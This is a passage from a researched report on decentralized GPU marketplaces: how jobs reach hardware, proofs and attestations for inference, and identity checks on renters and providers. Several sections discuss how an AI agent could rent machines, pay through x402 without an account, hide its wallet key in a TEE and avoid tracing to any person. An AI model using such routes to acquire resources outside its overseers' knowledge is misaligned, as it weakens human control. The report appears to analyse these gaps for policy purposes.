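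| FlashProve, 400.7 billion parameters | 24 texts of 1,024 | About 221 seconds | – | About 260 GB in the host computer | Solberg |

The comparison is rough. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for zkLLM with a 7-billion-parameter model, more than ten times the figure in the table, so the set-up evidently matters a lot. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, works on Llama 4 Maverick, which uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token. By default, its proof checks only the model's most likely next token, whereas a Sable proof covers every token of a reply. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a sample of a model's layers, and reports a single run on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

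Solberg puts the cost of a proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, or about $16 per million tokens. Running a model a quarter of the size in canisters cost $260,000 per million tokens in 2024. A few cents is a reasonable price for checking a decision that moves a large sum, and Allen and colleagues find proofs most useful for such decisions. They mention Qiro, a lending project that posts proofs of its credit scores on a blockchain so investors can confirm which model produced them.

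Smart contracts cannot yet check the newest proofs so easily. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 mebibytes, far too large for an Ethereum transaction, and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Solberg plans to replace it with a smaller proof that the check succeeded, but has built only part of that system. FlashProve's proofs are about 18.8 megabytes. The zkLLM proof in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* is 183 kilobytes, but it is for a much smaller model.

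The proof also applies to a whole-number version of the model, which does not behave exactly like the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original in 86.3 percent of positions. The loss on practical tasks may be small, because Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. Sable does not hide the weights, so Solberg recommends it only for open-weight models.

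Users who accept a weaker guarantee can use a much faster check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* presents a method in which the server commits to a record of all the model's intermediate values, and the checker inspects one random path through them. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check about 12. According to Allen and colleagues, checks of this kind can catch a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but they do not yet protect against one that fabricates the entire record.

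A server that produces full proofs needs more hardware than one that only runs the model. At Sable's rate, a GPU that spends one minute generating text needs another 41 to 50 minutes to produce the proof.

### Signatures from protected chips

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a chip that hides the program and data inside it from the machine's owner. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. When a program starts, the chip computes a hash of the code and signs it with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program they expect. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the customer can send data encrypted so that only the protected area can read it.

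Intel and AMD processors have had TEEs for years, and Nvidia added one to its data-center GPUs with the H100. Protecting a language model that runs on a GPU normally requires both the processor's TEE and the GPU's. The processor's TEE protects the surrounding software, while the GPU provides its own attestation and exchanges encrypted data with the processor.

A blockchain can use these signatures directly. The contract stores fingerprints of the model and the input, someone runs the model in a TEE, and the contract checks the chip's signature on the answer. Allen and colleagues call this highly efficient because the GPU runs the model once and nobody has to repeat or prove the work. TEEs are already common in crypto, where software running in them assembles nearly half of Ethereum's blocks.

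But the customer has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering. In 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used an inexpensive device placed between a processor and its memory to defeat protections on Intel or AMD chips, and in some cases to extract the keys that sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can make a program appear to be running in a TEE even though the machine's owner can read everything it does. TEE.fail showed that this also undermines Nvidia's protection for GPUs, which relies on the processor's attestation.

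Intel and AMD replied that they do not design these products to withstand attackers with physical access to the machine. That limit is reasonable for a large cloud company that locks its server rooms and screens its staff. It is a more serious weakness in a decentralized marketplace, where the provider may be a stranger with unlimited time alone with the hardware. A contract that checks only the signature will accept an attestation signed with a stolen key as genuine.

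An agent could use a TEE to keep its wallet key secret from the provider, as long as the protection held.

### A checked answer still needs a machine

Computer security traditionally has three goals: confidentiality, integrity (nobody has tampered with the result) and availability (the system is there when someone needs it). Allen and colleagues say that TEEs provide confidentiality and integrity, and that blockchains provide integrity and unusually high availability. A GPU working for a blockchain does not share that availability because its provider can unplug it, although a contract can then withhold payment or keep the provider's deposit.

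Checking answers could make an agent less dependent on any one provider. If a provider's machine were lost, a contract could pay whoever submits the next correct answer, and the person funding the contract would not have to trust the new provider. The new provider would still need a suitable GPU, the weights and the agent's saved state, and would have to be willing to take the job.

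## How does a job reach a GPU on Akash, Golem, Render and Bittensor?

The four networks differ in how much of the deal they put on a blockchain. Akash records the order, the bids, the lease and the payments. Golem and Render use a blockchain for little besides payment. Bittensor's blockchain pays suppliers according to their performance, while the businesses built on it deal with customers separately. Akash and a few of Bittensor's subnets come closest to offering a GPU server that can run almost any program for months.

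### Akash: a lease on the chain, a program off it

A job on Akash starts as a text file on the customer's computer. The customer uses the file to specify a container image, which packages a program with the other software it needs. The file also lists the processors, memory, storage and GPUs the program requires, and the highest price the customer will pay. For example, someone who wants to run an open-weight model might request one H100 and specify an image that contains model-serving software.

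The customer submits the request to the blockchain as a transaction, with a deposit. According to Akash's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, the chain gives the deployment a number, puts the deposit into an escrow account and opens an order that lasts about five minutes. Providers watch for new orders, and those with suitable hardware usually bid within two minutes. A bid cannot exceed the customer's maximum, and the provider sets the hardware aside while it waits for a decision. The customer picks a bid, which need not be the cheapest, and another transaction creates the lease and fixes the price.

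At this point the ledger shows an active lease, but the program isn't running yet. The customer's software sends the provider a manifest, the full instructions for starting the program, over an ordinary internet connection. The provider downloads the container image and starts the program on its own machines, typically within a minute. The customer can then read logs, check the program's status and connect to the container through the provider's gateway, a server whose address is in the provider's record on the chain.

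The chain therefore cannot detect whether the program works. If the image name is wrong or the provider has promised more hardware than it has, the program never starts, but the lease stays open and keeps drawing on the deposit. According to *Deploy with akt*, Akash's guide to its command-line tool, the tool warns the customer about the money at risk and prints the commands for retrying or closing the deployment, but does not close it automatically.

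Some Akash orders fail because no provider bids on them. *Prop 332*, a 2026 funding request from Overclock Labs, which develops much of Akash's software, acknowledges that customers often saw plenty of "available" GPUs, placed an order and received no bids, with no explanation. Nanos and colleagues had much the same problem when they tried to rent an H200. Overclock Labs has since built a screening tool that shows customers only the providers that would bid. This makes failed orders easier to understand but doesn't increase the number of GPUs.

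### Paying by the block

Akash originally took payment only in its own token, AKT, whose price swings made it awkward for both sides of a lease. Customers now pay in ACT, a credit pegged to the dollar, which they get by burning (permanently destroying) AKT or by paying with a card through Akash's website. If a safety mechanism pauses the creation of ACT, they can top up existing deployments with AKT.

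The escrow account pays the provider with every block, about every six seconds. In one of Akash's examples the winning bid is 8,500 millionths of an ACT per block, and the customer has put down 5 ACT, roughly the minimum. The hourly cost is:

0.0085 × 600 blocks = 5.1 ACT, or about $5.10

The deposit in Akash's example would last 59 minutes. The documentation lists it as lasting more than eight hours because of a misplaced decimal point in the price conversion. A customer who relied on that figure would lose the machine more than seven hours earlier than expected, since the containers stop as soon as the escrow account is empty and customers who pay from their own wallets get no automatic warning.

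A lease continues until the customer closes it, the money runs out or the provider closes it, which Akash calls rare. For services meant to run indefinitely, the documentation recommends keeping 30 to 90 days of payments in escrow. An agent with a wallet could make those deposits itself. It could also place the order, because the command-line tool can accept the cheapest bid and complete every other step unattended. Developers use this to release new versions of their software automatically.

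The customer can change the program's version or settings during a lease, with 10 to 30 seconds of downtime. A bigger GPU or more memory generally requires a new round of bidding and perhaps a new provider. Akash advises customers who need reliability to rent from several providers at once, put a load balancer (software that spreads requests among servers) in front of them, and plan their own recovery. This is ordinary advice for any cloud service, but it leaves customers to set up the backup system themselves and pay for the spare machines.

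Akash has recently added leases on machines with trusted execution environments. The command-line tool can request a fresh attestation from the provider, but as of early December 2026 Akash warns that the tool does not yet verify the hardware's signature or check which code is running. Without those checks, a customer can tell that the provider sent a new attestation but not whether a genuine protected chip produced it. Overclock Labs' funding request describes a separate web application feature for downloading and verifying the evidence.

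### The web console and the inference service

Most people who use Akash's website never use the blockchain directly. They sign up for the managed version, Akash Console, with an email address and a credit card, and Console holds a wallet for them. Their jobs still go through the same order, bid, lease and manifest steps. Akash's *How Funding Works* explains that Console converts the customer's dollar credits to ACT and keeps about two days of running costs in each deployment's escrow account. Console tops up these accounts for as long as the credits last, and customers can have it charge their card when the balance runs low. A deployment can then run unattended for months, unless the customer has set a time limit.

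Until 2026 the same website also served people with their own crypto wallets. Akash's *Console Split*, a design proposal from April, moved them to a separate application called Console Air, partly because each new feature had to work for both groups. By then, card customers made up over 85 percent of spending on Console. That figure excludes command-line users, so it doesn't cover the whole network, but it suggests that most of the website's business came from people who wanted a cheaper cloud and had no interest in crypto.

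The proposal defends the wallet route as "a defining property of Akash." Customers run Console Air on their own computers or host a copy. According to Akash's *Deploy with Console Air*, they sign every transaction themselves. If the managed website closed a customer's account, the customer could still use this route as long as a provider was willing to bid. Overclock Labs, the company that makes the software, asked the network's community fund for $395,812 for one quarter's work on these applications, including a reserve against swings in the price of AKT.

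AkashML, an inference service, also hides the machine from the customer. Murty's *AkashML* announced the service with three open-weight models, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Customers open an account, receive an API key and pay per text token. At launch, output from the Llama model cost $0.40 per million tokens. The service accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so developers can switch an existing application to it by changing one line of code.

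An agent could use AkashML for its model and run the rest of its software on a small server elsewhere. It would not have to find a GPU, load the weights or keep the model running. The GPUs behind AkashML come from a decentralized supply, but the agent would still need an account with the people who run the service, as it would with any other seller of inference, and it could use only the models they choose to host.

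### Akash's move to Solana

Akash has run its own blockchain, built with the Cosmos toolkit, and must pay about 100 validators to maintain it. Greg Osuri, the founder, said in October 2025 that the network would leave that chain, and The Block reported that he considered Solana a "strong contender" to replace it. Token holders voted on Proposal 346 from October 26 to November 2, 2026, and Daodu reports that it passed with 97.3 percent in favor and 69.4 percent turnout.

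The vote covers only the token, approving a Solana version of AKT, exchangeable one for one, and a one-way portal that will stay open for two years. Moving the marketplace requires a separate proposal, which has no date yet. The 24 months mentioned in news of the vote is how long holders have to move their tokens. The orders and leases could move sooner, later or not at all. The plan is to test the marketplace with at least 25 providers for at least six weeks, then hold a 14-day rehearsal.

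Solana's *Migrate a Cosmos app chain* describes how AKT moves from the Akash chain to Solana. A holder sends AKT to a module on the Akash chain, which locks it. A program on Solana checks the Akash chain's block headers, the short summaries that its validators sign. Once a second program has proof of the deposit, it creates the same amount of AKT on Solana. Holders have to trust the Akash validators, the program that checks their signatures, and whoever can change the programs on Solana. The Akash chain also has to keep running for as long as the bridge does, so the network will still have to pay for its validators at first. When the Solana Foundation wrote the guide, Akash had published the code but did not have a working version on Solana's main network.

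The eventual savings could be large. Daodu cites Akash's projection that all its marketplace transactions would cost 0.075 SOL a day on Solana, or about $7 at the early November price.

### Golem: a private agreement and a virtual machine

Golem raised money in 2016 to build a worldwide supercomputer from people's spare machines. The company Golem Factory develops the software. The buyer is called a requestor, and the seller, as on Akash, is called a provider. As of 2025, both run a program called Yagna, which finds partners, negotiates and handles payment.

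Providers and requestors reach a deal without a blockchain. Providers publish offers that state their hardware and prices, and requestors publish demands. The requestor's software compares the offers with its demand, exchanges proposals with suitable providers and signs an agreement with one. These are messages between computers, so there is no public record of the agreement unless one of the parties publishes it.

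The requestor packages the program as a task image, usually by using a Golem tool to convert an ordinary container image to the network's own format. The requestor uploads the task image, typically to a registry that Golem Factory maintains. The provider downloads it and starts it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the program apart from the rest of the provider's system. The requestor's software sends in files and commands and collects the results. For example, it might divide 1,000 pictures among 20 providers, sending each provider one picture at a time and reassigning any picture whose provider disappears before finishing it.

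On Golem, the requestor normally pays after the work is done, though long jobs can include payments along the way. While the job runs, the provider sends debit notes, which are running statements of what the requestor owes, and then an invoice at the end. The requestor's software accepts these and pays in GLM, Golem's token, usually on Polygon, a cheaper network linked to Ethereum. The provider carries most of the risk of not being paid, which Akash removes with escrow, although Golem has added an option to lock a deposit in a smart contract.

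Golem limits programs' access to the internet, which matters for an agent. By default, the virtual machine has no access. A requestor who needs it must attach a manifest listing the addresses the program will contact, and providers usually allow only those on a list of approved sites. Wider access requires a digital signature from someone the provider trusts, or a provider who has chosen looser settings. These rules protect providers, who might otherwise be held responsible for a stranger's traffic on their home internet connections.

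An agent that browses the web, calls an outside model and checks its email would soon run into those limits. Golem supports long-running services as well as short tasks, but visitors normally reach a service through the requestor's computer, which also has to keep accepting the provider's debit notes. If that computer goes offline for long, the provider can end the agreement. An agent on Golem would therefore need another machine elsewhere to act as its requestor.

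Golem's GPU service is also newer than the rest of the network. For years providers offered mainly CPU time, and Golem Factory began testing Nvidia cards for general computing around 2023. The network suits work that a requestor can split into independent pieces, resending any that fail. It is less suited to running a language model that has to stay loaded and answer requests all day.

### Render: from film frames to general computing

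Render began as a way for 3D artists to borrow each other's graphics cards. Its founder is Jules Urbach, whose company OTOY makes OctaneRender, a program that turns a 3D scene into a realistic image by simulating the paths of light. A desktop computer can take many minutes to render a single frame, and a ten-second animation at 30 frames a second has 300. No frame depends on another, so 100 computers can render three each.

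An artist packs the scene, with its models and textures, into one file, uploads it to Render's website and chooses a service level, which affects price and speed. Render's software then assigns frames to node operators, the network's name for providers, based on their hardware and record. The operators' computers render the frames and send them back, and the artist sees watermarked previews before accepting the work. None of these steps takes place on a blockchain.

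Render handles payment at least partly on a blockchain. Customers buy credits by card or pay in RENDER, the network's token, which moved from Ethereum to Solana in late 2023. The network burns tokens to match what customers spend on jobs and creates new ones on a fixed schedule to reward operators. Akash borrowed the general idea of burning one token to create another for its dollar-pegged credits.

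Only node operators that Render has admitted can sell on its network. As of 2025, a person who wanted to offer a graphics card submitted an application describing the hardware and joined a waiting list, and Render admitted operators as demand grew. The operator's software then measured the card's speed with OTOY's benchmark.

An agent cannot run on Render's rendering service because the customer supplies a scene, not a program. The operator's computer opens the scene in software that Render supports, produces an image and moves on to the next frame. A rendering job can use hundreds of powerful GPUs, but the customer does not control any of them.

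Render has been adding more general computing work. In 2023 its token holders voted to let io.net, a separate GPU marketplace, use some of the network's idle cards. In 2025 they approved a dedicated network for AI and other computing jobs, with its own operators and a first trial in the United States, and that December Render introduced a service called Dispersed to sell this computing. On these services, the company that accepts a job decides what software may run and for how long, so counting every graphics card on Render as a machine that an agent could rent would badly overstate the supply.

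### Bittensor: paying suppliers by their scores

Bittensor is not itself a rental market. It is a blockchain that pays people in its token, TAO, for doing tasks that others judge useful. The network has up to 128 subnets, each a separate contest with its own task. One subnet might reward predictions of stock prices and another might reward computing power. (They have nothing to do with the Internet Computer's subnets.)

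In each subnet, miners do the task and validators test them. Unlike a Bitcoin miner, a Bittensor miner might run a language model or rent out a GPU. The subnet's owner writes the software that sets the task and the tests. The tasks and tests run on ordinary computers, and the blockchain records only the participants, the amount of TAO behind each validator, the scores and the payments.

The payments are called emissions because they are new tokens. The blockchain adds a block about every 12 seconds. Each block has created half a TAO since the rate halved in December 2025, which adds up to 3,600 TAO a day across the network. Subnets compete for shares of these tokens. Since early 2025, each subnet has also had its own token, and the market for that token influences how much the subnet receives. Within a subnet, 41 percent of the rewards go to miners, 41 percent to validators and the people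 who back them, and 18 percent to the owner.

A method called Yuma Consensus combines the validators' scores and limits the damage that one dishonest validator can do. Suppose three validators hold 40, 35 and 25 percent of the stake, the TAO that gives them their voting power. They think a certain miner deserves 10, 12 and 60 percent of the miners' rewards. The method looks for the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake would support. That is 12 percent, because the second and third validators hold 60 percent of the stake between them and both scored the miner at least that high. It cuts the third score to 12 and takes the weighted average:

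0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 12 + 0.25 × 12 = 11.2 percent

Without the cut, the miner would have received 23.2 percent. The method also adjusts the results so that the miners' shares add up to 100 percent. The protection fails if validators with most of the stake collude. It also doesn't protect against a badly designed test, since honest validators can agree on a score that measures the wrong thing.

Several subnets now sell computing to the public. Emissions give them an unusual advantage, because miners can earn tokens for their GPUs even when no customer is using them. This can keep rental prices low while the token is valuable, but miners who joined for the tokens have a reason to leave if the token's price falls.

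Chutes, which the developer group Rayon Labs built on subnet 64, mainly sells inference on open-weight models. A customer gets an API key and sends requests to Chutes' servers, which pass them to miners' GPUs. Developers can also upload their own code with a description of the hardware it needs, and miners start copies of it when requests arrive. Copies that get no requests can shut down, so Chutes works well for a model that answers questions but less well for an agent whose process must keep running between requests. The reseller OpenRouter has offered models through Chutes.

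Lium, on subnet 51, works much more like an ordinary rental company. Miners list their machines, and the subnet's validators check that the GPUs match the miners' descriptions. The renter adds money to an account on Lium's website, chooses a machine and pays by the hour for remote access to a container on it. The renter can install almost any software and leave it running while the balance lasts. A team called Datura developed the service, formerly called Celium.

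Targon, on subnet 4, started with inference and moved toward renting machines with protected chips. Its developer, Manifold Labs, uses attestations from Intel or AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs to check that a miner has the promised hardware and runs the expected software. Renters get more privacy than in a plain container, though physical attacks such as TEE.fail might still defeat this protection.

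On these three subnets, the customer's order goes to a company's website or server, and the rental does not appear on the blockchain as a lease. If the website went down, the blockchain would still have a record of which miners took part and how they scored, but customers would have no standard way to order a GPU from them. On Akash, a customer with a wallet can send an order straight to the blockchain.

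### The routes compared

The table covers the normal way of using each service. "Entry point" means the website or software through which most customers place a job.

| Service | What a customer can run | Long-lived program | Payment | Who runs or develops the usual entry point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash, with own wallet | Almost any container | Yes, until either side closes the lease or the money runs out | ACT from escrow, every block | The customer runs it; Overclock Labs develops much of the software |
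| Akash Console | Almost any container | Yes, while credits last | Credit card | Overclock Labs |
| AkashML | Prompts to the models on offer | No | Account credits, by the text token | Akash's core team |
| Golem | A program in a virtual machine, with limited internet access | Yes, but the requestor's computer must stay online | GLM, usually after the work | The customer runs it; Golem Factory develops it |
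| Render, 3D rendering | Scenes for supported rendering software | No | RENDER or credits bought by card | OTOY and the Render Network Foundation |
| Render, general computing | AI and other GPU jobs that the service accepts | Depends on the service | Depends on the service | Render's team or a partner such as io.net |
| Chutes (Bittensor) | Prompts to hosted models, or the customer's own code | Partly; idle copies can shut down | Account balance or subscription | The Chutes team, originally Rayon Labs |
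| Targon (Bittensor) | Programs on rented machines, many with protected chips | Yes, while the balance lasts | Account balance | Manifold Labs |
| Lium (Bittensor) | Almost any container | Yes, while the balance lasts | Account balance, by the hour | Datura |

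## Can compute be rented on these networks without identity checks?

A renter can get a machine on Akash or Golem with a crypto wallet and some tokens, without giving a name or opening an account. Dispersed, Render's service for AI and other computing jobs, requires a legal name, nationality and home address. Bittensor has no common policy, because the team behind each subnet deals with its own customers.

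### What "no KYC" can mean

People use "no KYC" to mean four different things: no account, no verified identity, no payment trail and no screening of how customers use the service. A service can offer one of these without the rest. A customer who signs up with an email address and a card has an account and leaves a payment trail, even if the seller never sees an identity document.

An account gives the seller something to suspend and a place to keep records. Verifying an identity means checking the customer's name against a passport or other evidence. A payment trail lets investigators trace a payment to a person later, even if the seller never learned who that person was. Screening of use means checking what the customer's program does. A seller can screen use or verify identity without doing the other.

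A blockchain attaches no name to a wallet address, but it makes every transaction involving that address public. On Akash, the public record includes the customer's deposits, the hardware they ordered, the price and the provider they chose. Suppose a customer withdraws 500 AKT from an exchange to a wallet on Monday and uses that wallet to lease a GPU on Tuesday. Anyone can see both transactions, and the exchange has normally checked the customer's identity. If a court orders the exchange to disclose the customer's name, investigators can connect it to every lease paid for from that wallet, including those from years earlier.

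Golem Network's *Terms* (2023) includes a privacy notice, written for the project's test network, which warns users that their addresses, deposits and payments go onto a public chain, along with the addresses of the people they deal with. Probably nobody can remove these records. But they identify a person only if someone can connect an address to that person. If an AI agent generated its own key and earned its own tokens, investigators might not be able to trace its wallet to any person, though they could still watch its spending.

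### Akash has two entrances

Customers of the managed website, Akash Console, sign in with Google, GitHub or a six-digit code sent by email, according to Akash Network's *Console Onboarding Guide*. They get one dollar of trial credit and a choice of ready-made programs. One program, an AI agent called Agent Zero, costs about $3.41 a month because it runs without a GPU. Another, a chatbot that uses the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B, costs about $1.50 an hour on one GPU. Trial credit doesn't cover GPUs, so a new customer can try the agent's software but has to add money before renting a GPU to run a model.

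Akash's pages are inconsistent about whether the trial requires a card. The onboarding guide says customers can start without one, but Akash Network's *Getting Started* lists a card as required "for identity verification only," to prevent abuse. Akash Network's *Console* (2025), a plan marked as completed on November 7, 2025, also made a valid card a condition of the trial. The inconsistency matters little for anyone who wants a GPU, since the managed site takes payment only by card. Akash doesn't ask these customers for a passport, but the bank that issued the card has usually checked the cardholder's identity.

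The wallet route requires much less personal information. It moved from the main website to Console Air on May 18, 2026, the date announced in Beauchamp's *Introducing Console Air*. Akash Network's *Console Air Onboarding* lists a crypto wallet as the only login, and customers need about 1 AKT to begin. They give no email address, name or card number. The Akash design proposal describes the result as having "no gatekeeping layer between the user and the chain." Customers who use the command line also need only a wallet.

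Beauchamp points out that both applications lead to the same providers and the same blockchain. The card requirement therefore applies only to the website, and Akash can tighten it without affecting anyone who orders with a wallet.

Akash also offers a chat service, AkashChat, where people can use hosted models anonymously at a limited rate, according to Akash Network's *Terms of Service*. The service lets them query a model but doesn't give them a machine to run programs on.

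### Golem asks for a wallet, and its providers may ask for more

To rent on Golem, a person installs the Yagna software, creates an access key on their own computer and gets some GLM tokens. Golem Network's *Yagna installation for requestors* describes these steps, none of which involves registering with the company, Golem Factory. Under the terms of August 14, 2023, the contract is only between the renter and the provider, so Golem Factory has no customer to identify. During installation, the company asks users to share statistics, including their IP address, but they can decline.

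Golem has rules about use but relies on users to follow them. Its 2023 terms ban malware, fraud and illegal material. The Golem Network's *User Interaction Guidelines* (2019) banned money laundering, extortion and the financing of terrorism, and had users declare that they were adults and that the law allowed them to use the network. Neither document provides for anyone to check a user's identity or inspect a program before it runs.

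Golem's limits on internet access act as screening in practice. A provider can lift them for everyone, but Golem Network warns that this is as risky as running an exit node on Tor, a system that hides where internet traffic comes from.

Golem Factory's technical specification *GAP-31 Node Descriptor* lets requestors attach signed identification to their orders so that providers can give wider access to those they trust. An anonymous customer can still buy computation on a machine that is almost completely isolated.

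### Render's computing service asks for a name and address

Dispersed (2026) requires every user to provide their full legal name, email address, nationality and home address, under terms that took effect on May 21, 2026. The Render Network Foundation, a Cayman Islands organization that represents the service, may also ask for a government identity document or proof of address, and may suspend anyone who doesn't provide it. Users must be at least 18 and have an account. They normally pay by credit card, debit card or gift card, and keep a payment method on file. The foundation may share their data with the police.

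These are the strictest published requirements for renters on any of the four networks, but the terms let the foundation decide whether to ask for documents. If it does not ask, it may have only the name that the customer typed. The foundation also accepts no liability for losses caused by false information.

The terms for GPU suppliers, which Dispersed (2026) put into effect on May 6, include a similar hedge. The foundation promises "reasonable efforts" to check customers' identities and backgrounds before letting them in, but elsewhere it makes no claim to have vetted them and warns that some may be "bad actors." The requirement formally covers customers who arrive through other companies' services, whom the foundation may never deal with directly. It is therefore unclear how strictly the foundation applies its published policy, though the policy itself is clear.

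Screening what customers do with the GPUs is harder still. The foundation's terms for operators make the owner of each GPU responsible for monitoring customers' activity on it, but also forbid the owner to capture or store a job's data, network traffic or processes. An owner could notice that a machine was unusually busy or contacting unusual addresses, but might have trouble keeping any evidence without breaking the second rule. On any rented machine, protecting customers' privacy makes it harder to supervise them.

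### Bittensor leaves the question to each subnet

Each compute subnet sells through its own website or server, so one subnet's policies do not apply to the others. As of 2025, a developer could register with Chutes by choosing a username and signing a message with a Bittensor wallet, and Lium's customers could fund their accounts with TAO. Such an account may have no verified name attached, but the company can still close it.

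Suppliers have to provide little information to the blockchain itself. A miner registers a key on a subnet and pays a fee in TAO. The validators' tests can show whether a GPU is genuine, but not who owns it.

### Is decentralization what removes the check?

Ordinary GPU hosts often ask for little more identification than these networks do. Vast.ai, which runs a marketplace for other people's GPUs without a blockchain, has for years let customers sign up with an email address and pay by card or cryptocurrency. RunPod, another conventional host, also accepts cards and cryptocurrency. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, an entry in a database of companies' terms, reproduces a clause in which RunPod's customers declare that they are not on American or other sanctions lists. The clause itself relies on the customer's word, though a false declaration is grounds for immediate suspension.

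Some decentralized marketplaces require accounts. Clore connects renters with hobbyists and small crypto miners and encourages payment in its own token. Nanos, Nishball and Patel had trouble signing up for an account when they reviewed the service in *Clore*. OctaSpace's *Terms & Conditions* sets a minimum age of 18 and describes a dashboard where customers manage their logins, bills and sessions. It also lists deploying AI agents as a possible use of rented machines.

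| Service | Account | What the renter provides | Where the payment leaves a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash Console | Yes | Email, Google or GitHub login, and a card for GPUs | Bank and card company |
| Akash, with own wallet | No | Wallet address | Public blockchain |
| Golem | No | Wallet address; signed identification is optional | Public blockchain |
| Dispersed (Render) | Yes | Legal name, email, nationality and home address; documents on request | Usually bank and card company |
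| Chutes (Bittensor), 2025 | Yes | Username and wallet signature | Account records, and the blockchain for payments in TAO |
| RunPod | Yes | Login details and a declaration about sanctions | Card company, or the blockchain for crypto payments |

Dispersed rents out GPUs that belong to many independent owners, yet it asks customers for more identifying information than RunPod does, so distributed ownership evidently doesn't remove identity checks. Customers on Akash and Golem avoid these checks because they can order and pay without going through a company that keeps customer accounts.

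For a renter today, using a wallet on Akash differs little in practice from using an email address at a conventional host. The difference would grow if sellers became stricter. RunPod could demand a passport from every customer by changing its sign-up page, and a legal duty could force it to. Imposing the same check across Akash would be harder. Overclock Labs controls the managed website and each provider can set rules for its own machines, but checking every wallet would require a change to the network's shared software, with the agreement of the people who run it.

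Some participants have considered checking renters. Akash Network's *Provider Audit Working Group* listed "KYC-based auditing on providers and tenants" among its ideas, with outside companies doing the verification, but left the details undecided. ("Tenant" is Akash's word for a renter.)

### Paying a website without an account

Websites that sell a model's answers have usually required an account so they can bill customers. The x402 payment standard lets a program pay for each request instead.

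The name x402 comes from 402, a status code that has been part of the web since the 1990s. Web servers send a three-digit status code when they answer a request, such as 404 for a missing page. Code 402 means "Payment Required," but few sites used it because there was no standard way to state a price or pay it. Coinbase, an American crypto exchange, wrote x402 to provide one. Allen, Whiteside and colleagues at Cloudflare, a web services company, report in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* that sites on Cloudflare send more than a billion 402 responses a day.

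Suppose an agent needs market data that costs one cent. It sends an ordinary web request, and the server replies with code 402, the price, the token it accepts and the address to pay. The agent's wallet signs an authorization for that amount, and the agent resends the request with the authorization attached. A facilitator, a service that handles payments for the seller, checks the authorization and moves the money on a blockchain. The server then returns the data. According to Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed, the whole exchange takes a few seconds and requires no human approval, though developers can have the agent ask a person before it pays.

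An agent can pay through x402 without opening an account or giving the seller a name. x402 is best suited to small purchases, such as a model's answer or a search result, but sellers can use it to charge for anything. Conway Cloud, a service aimed at AI agents, uses it to sell whole servers.

Several parties can still block the payment. The seller chooses whether to offer x402, what to charge and which requests to answer, and can add a login at any time. A facilitator can decline to process money from a particular wallet, for instance if its address is on a sanctions list. If the agent pays in USDC, Circle can freeze the agent's tokens. The wallet provider may also be able to block the payment. In one of Base's examples, the agent reaches its money through a wallet service called Sponge and needs an access key from that company, so it still has to have an account with Sponge even though it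 doesn't need one with each seller.

The standard may also become less anonymous as larger businesses adopt it. Allen, Whiteside and colleagues propose a version in which the agent signs a promise to pay and the seller collects later, perhaps once a day by card or bank transfer. The seller would look up the agent's public key in an online directory to verify who is buying and charge the right account. This version would not require a blockchain. Base's guide follows its x402 instructions with a page on registering an agent and verifying its identity.

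### Checks on providers, and providers who choose their customers

These networks have put more work into identifying providers than into identifying renters. Provider identity matters to renters, who may be handing private data and money to a stranger. Akash Network's early proposal *Trusted Providers* acknowledges that removing the broker from the market makes it harder to filter out bad actors.

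Anyone can register as an Akash provider. According to Akash Network's *Provider Audit*, providers who want an official "audited" badge must publish their organization's name, an email address, a website and their location on the blockchain, along with the names of their internet provider and hosting company. They must also be reachable on Discord, a chat service, and pass a benchmark. The badge is optional, but renters can restrict their orders to providers who have it, according to Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*.

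Owners of gaming cards can join through Homenode, a program that accepts the Nvidia RTX 4090 and 5090. Under Overclock Labs' *Terms of Service* (February 18, 2026), they supply a name, email address, password and wallet address. They also declare that they are not under US sanctions and are not citizens or residents of places such as Iran or North Korea.

Akash Network's *AEP-86* proposes replacing the badge with five levels of verification. Providers at the lowest level would stay anonymous and would only have to register and keep their software reachable. At the second level, approved auditors would confirm who operates the machines, using a business registration, ownership of a web domain or a digital credential. The highest level would require a business registration and an inspection of the data center. The suggested deadline for responding to a critical incident, such as a security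 breach, is 72 hours at the second level and one hour at the highest. By default, Akash Console would show only providers whose hardware and location an auditor had tested. But a renter who set no minimum level could still use an anonymous provider, and the plan includes no comparable levels for renters.

Render already checks its suppliers. Under the operators' terms, Dispersed admits providers from a waiting list and requires their legal name, date of birth, nationality and home address, as well as a Solana wallet for rewards.

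Ratio1, a newer network for running AI applications on other people's machines, builds identity checks into its software. In *Ratio1*, Damian, Bleotiu and colleagues (2025) compare its operators to licensed franchisees. Each operator passes an identity check and links a wallet to it. The wallet holds a license, which is a unique token tied to one machine. The software will not start without a valid license, so the network can trace each machine to a verified person. The network can also deactivate operators who don't meet its standards.

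Damian and colleagues argue that other decentralized projects leave it unclear what happens after someone uses them illegally, whereas Amazon's cloud business can suspend the customer's account. The identity check described in the white paper applies to operators, not to the people who deploy programs. Identifying operators solves part of the problem, because there is a known person to contact if a Ratio1 machine hosts something harmful, but that person may not know whose program it is.

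Providers can also choose whom to serve. According to Akash Network's *Reserved Instances* (2024), a provider can set Akash's software to bid only on orders from a list of approved wallets. The list is meant for reserving machines for particular customers, but a provider could also use it to serve only people it has identified. It is awkward to use because it covers all of a provider's machines and customers have to contact the provider directly to be added.

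Companies that sell to large businesses have commercial reasons to know their customers anyway. Aethir, another decentralized network, rents out data-center GPUs such as the H100 and H200 and offers enterprise contracts for long-running work, according to D-Central's *Decentralized Compute & DePIN Networks*, an overview last reviewed in June 2026. A business that signs such a contract has to identify itself. If the owners of the best GPUs come to prefer such customers, fewer of them will bid on Akash orders, though anyone with a wallet will still be able to place one.

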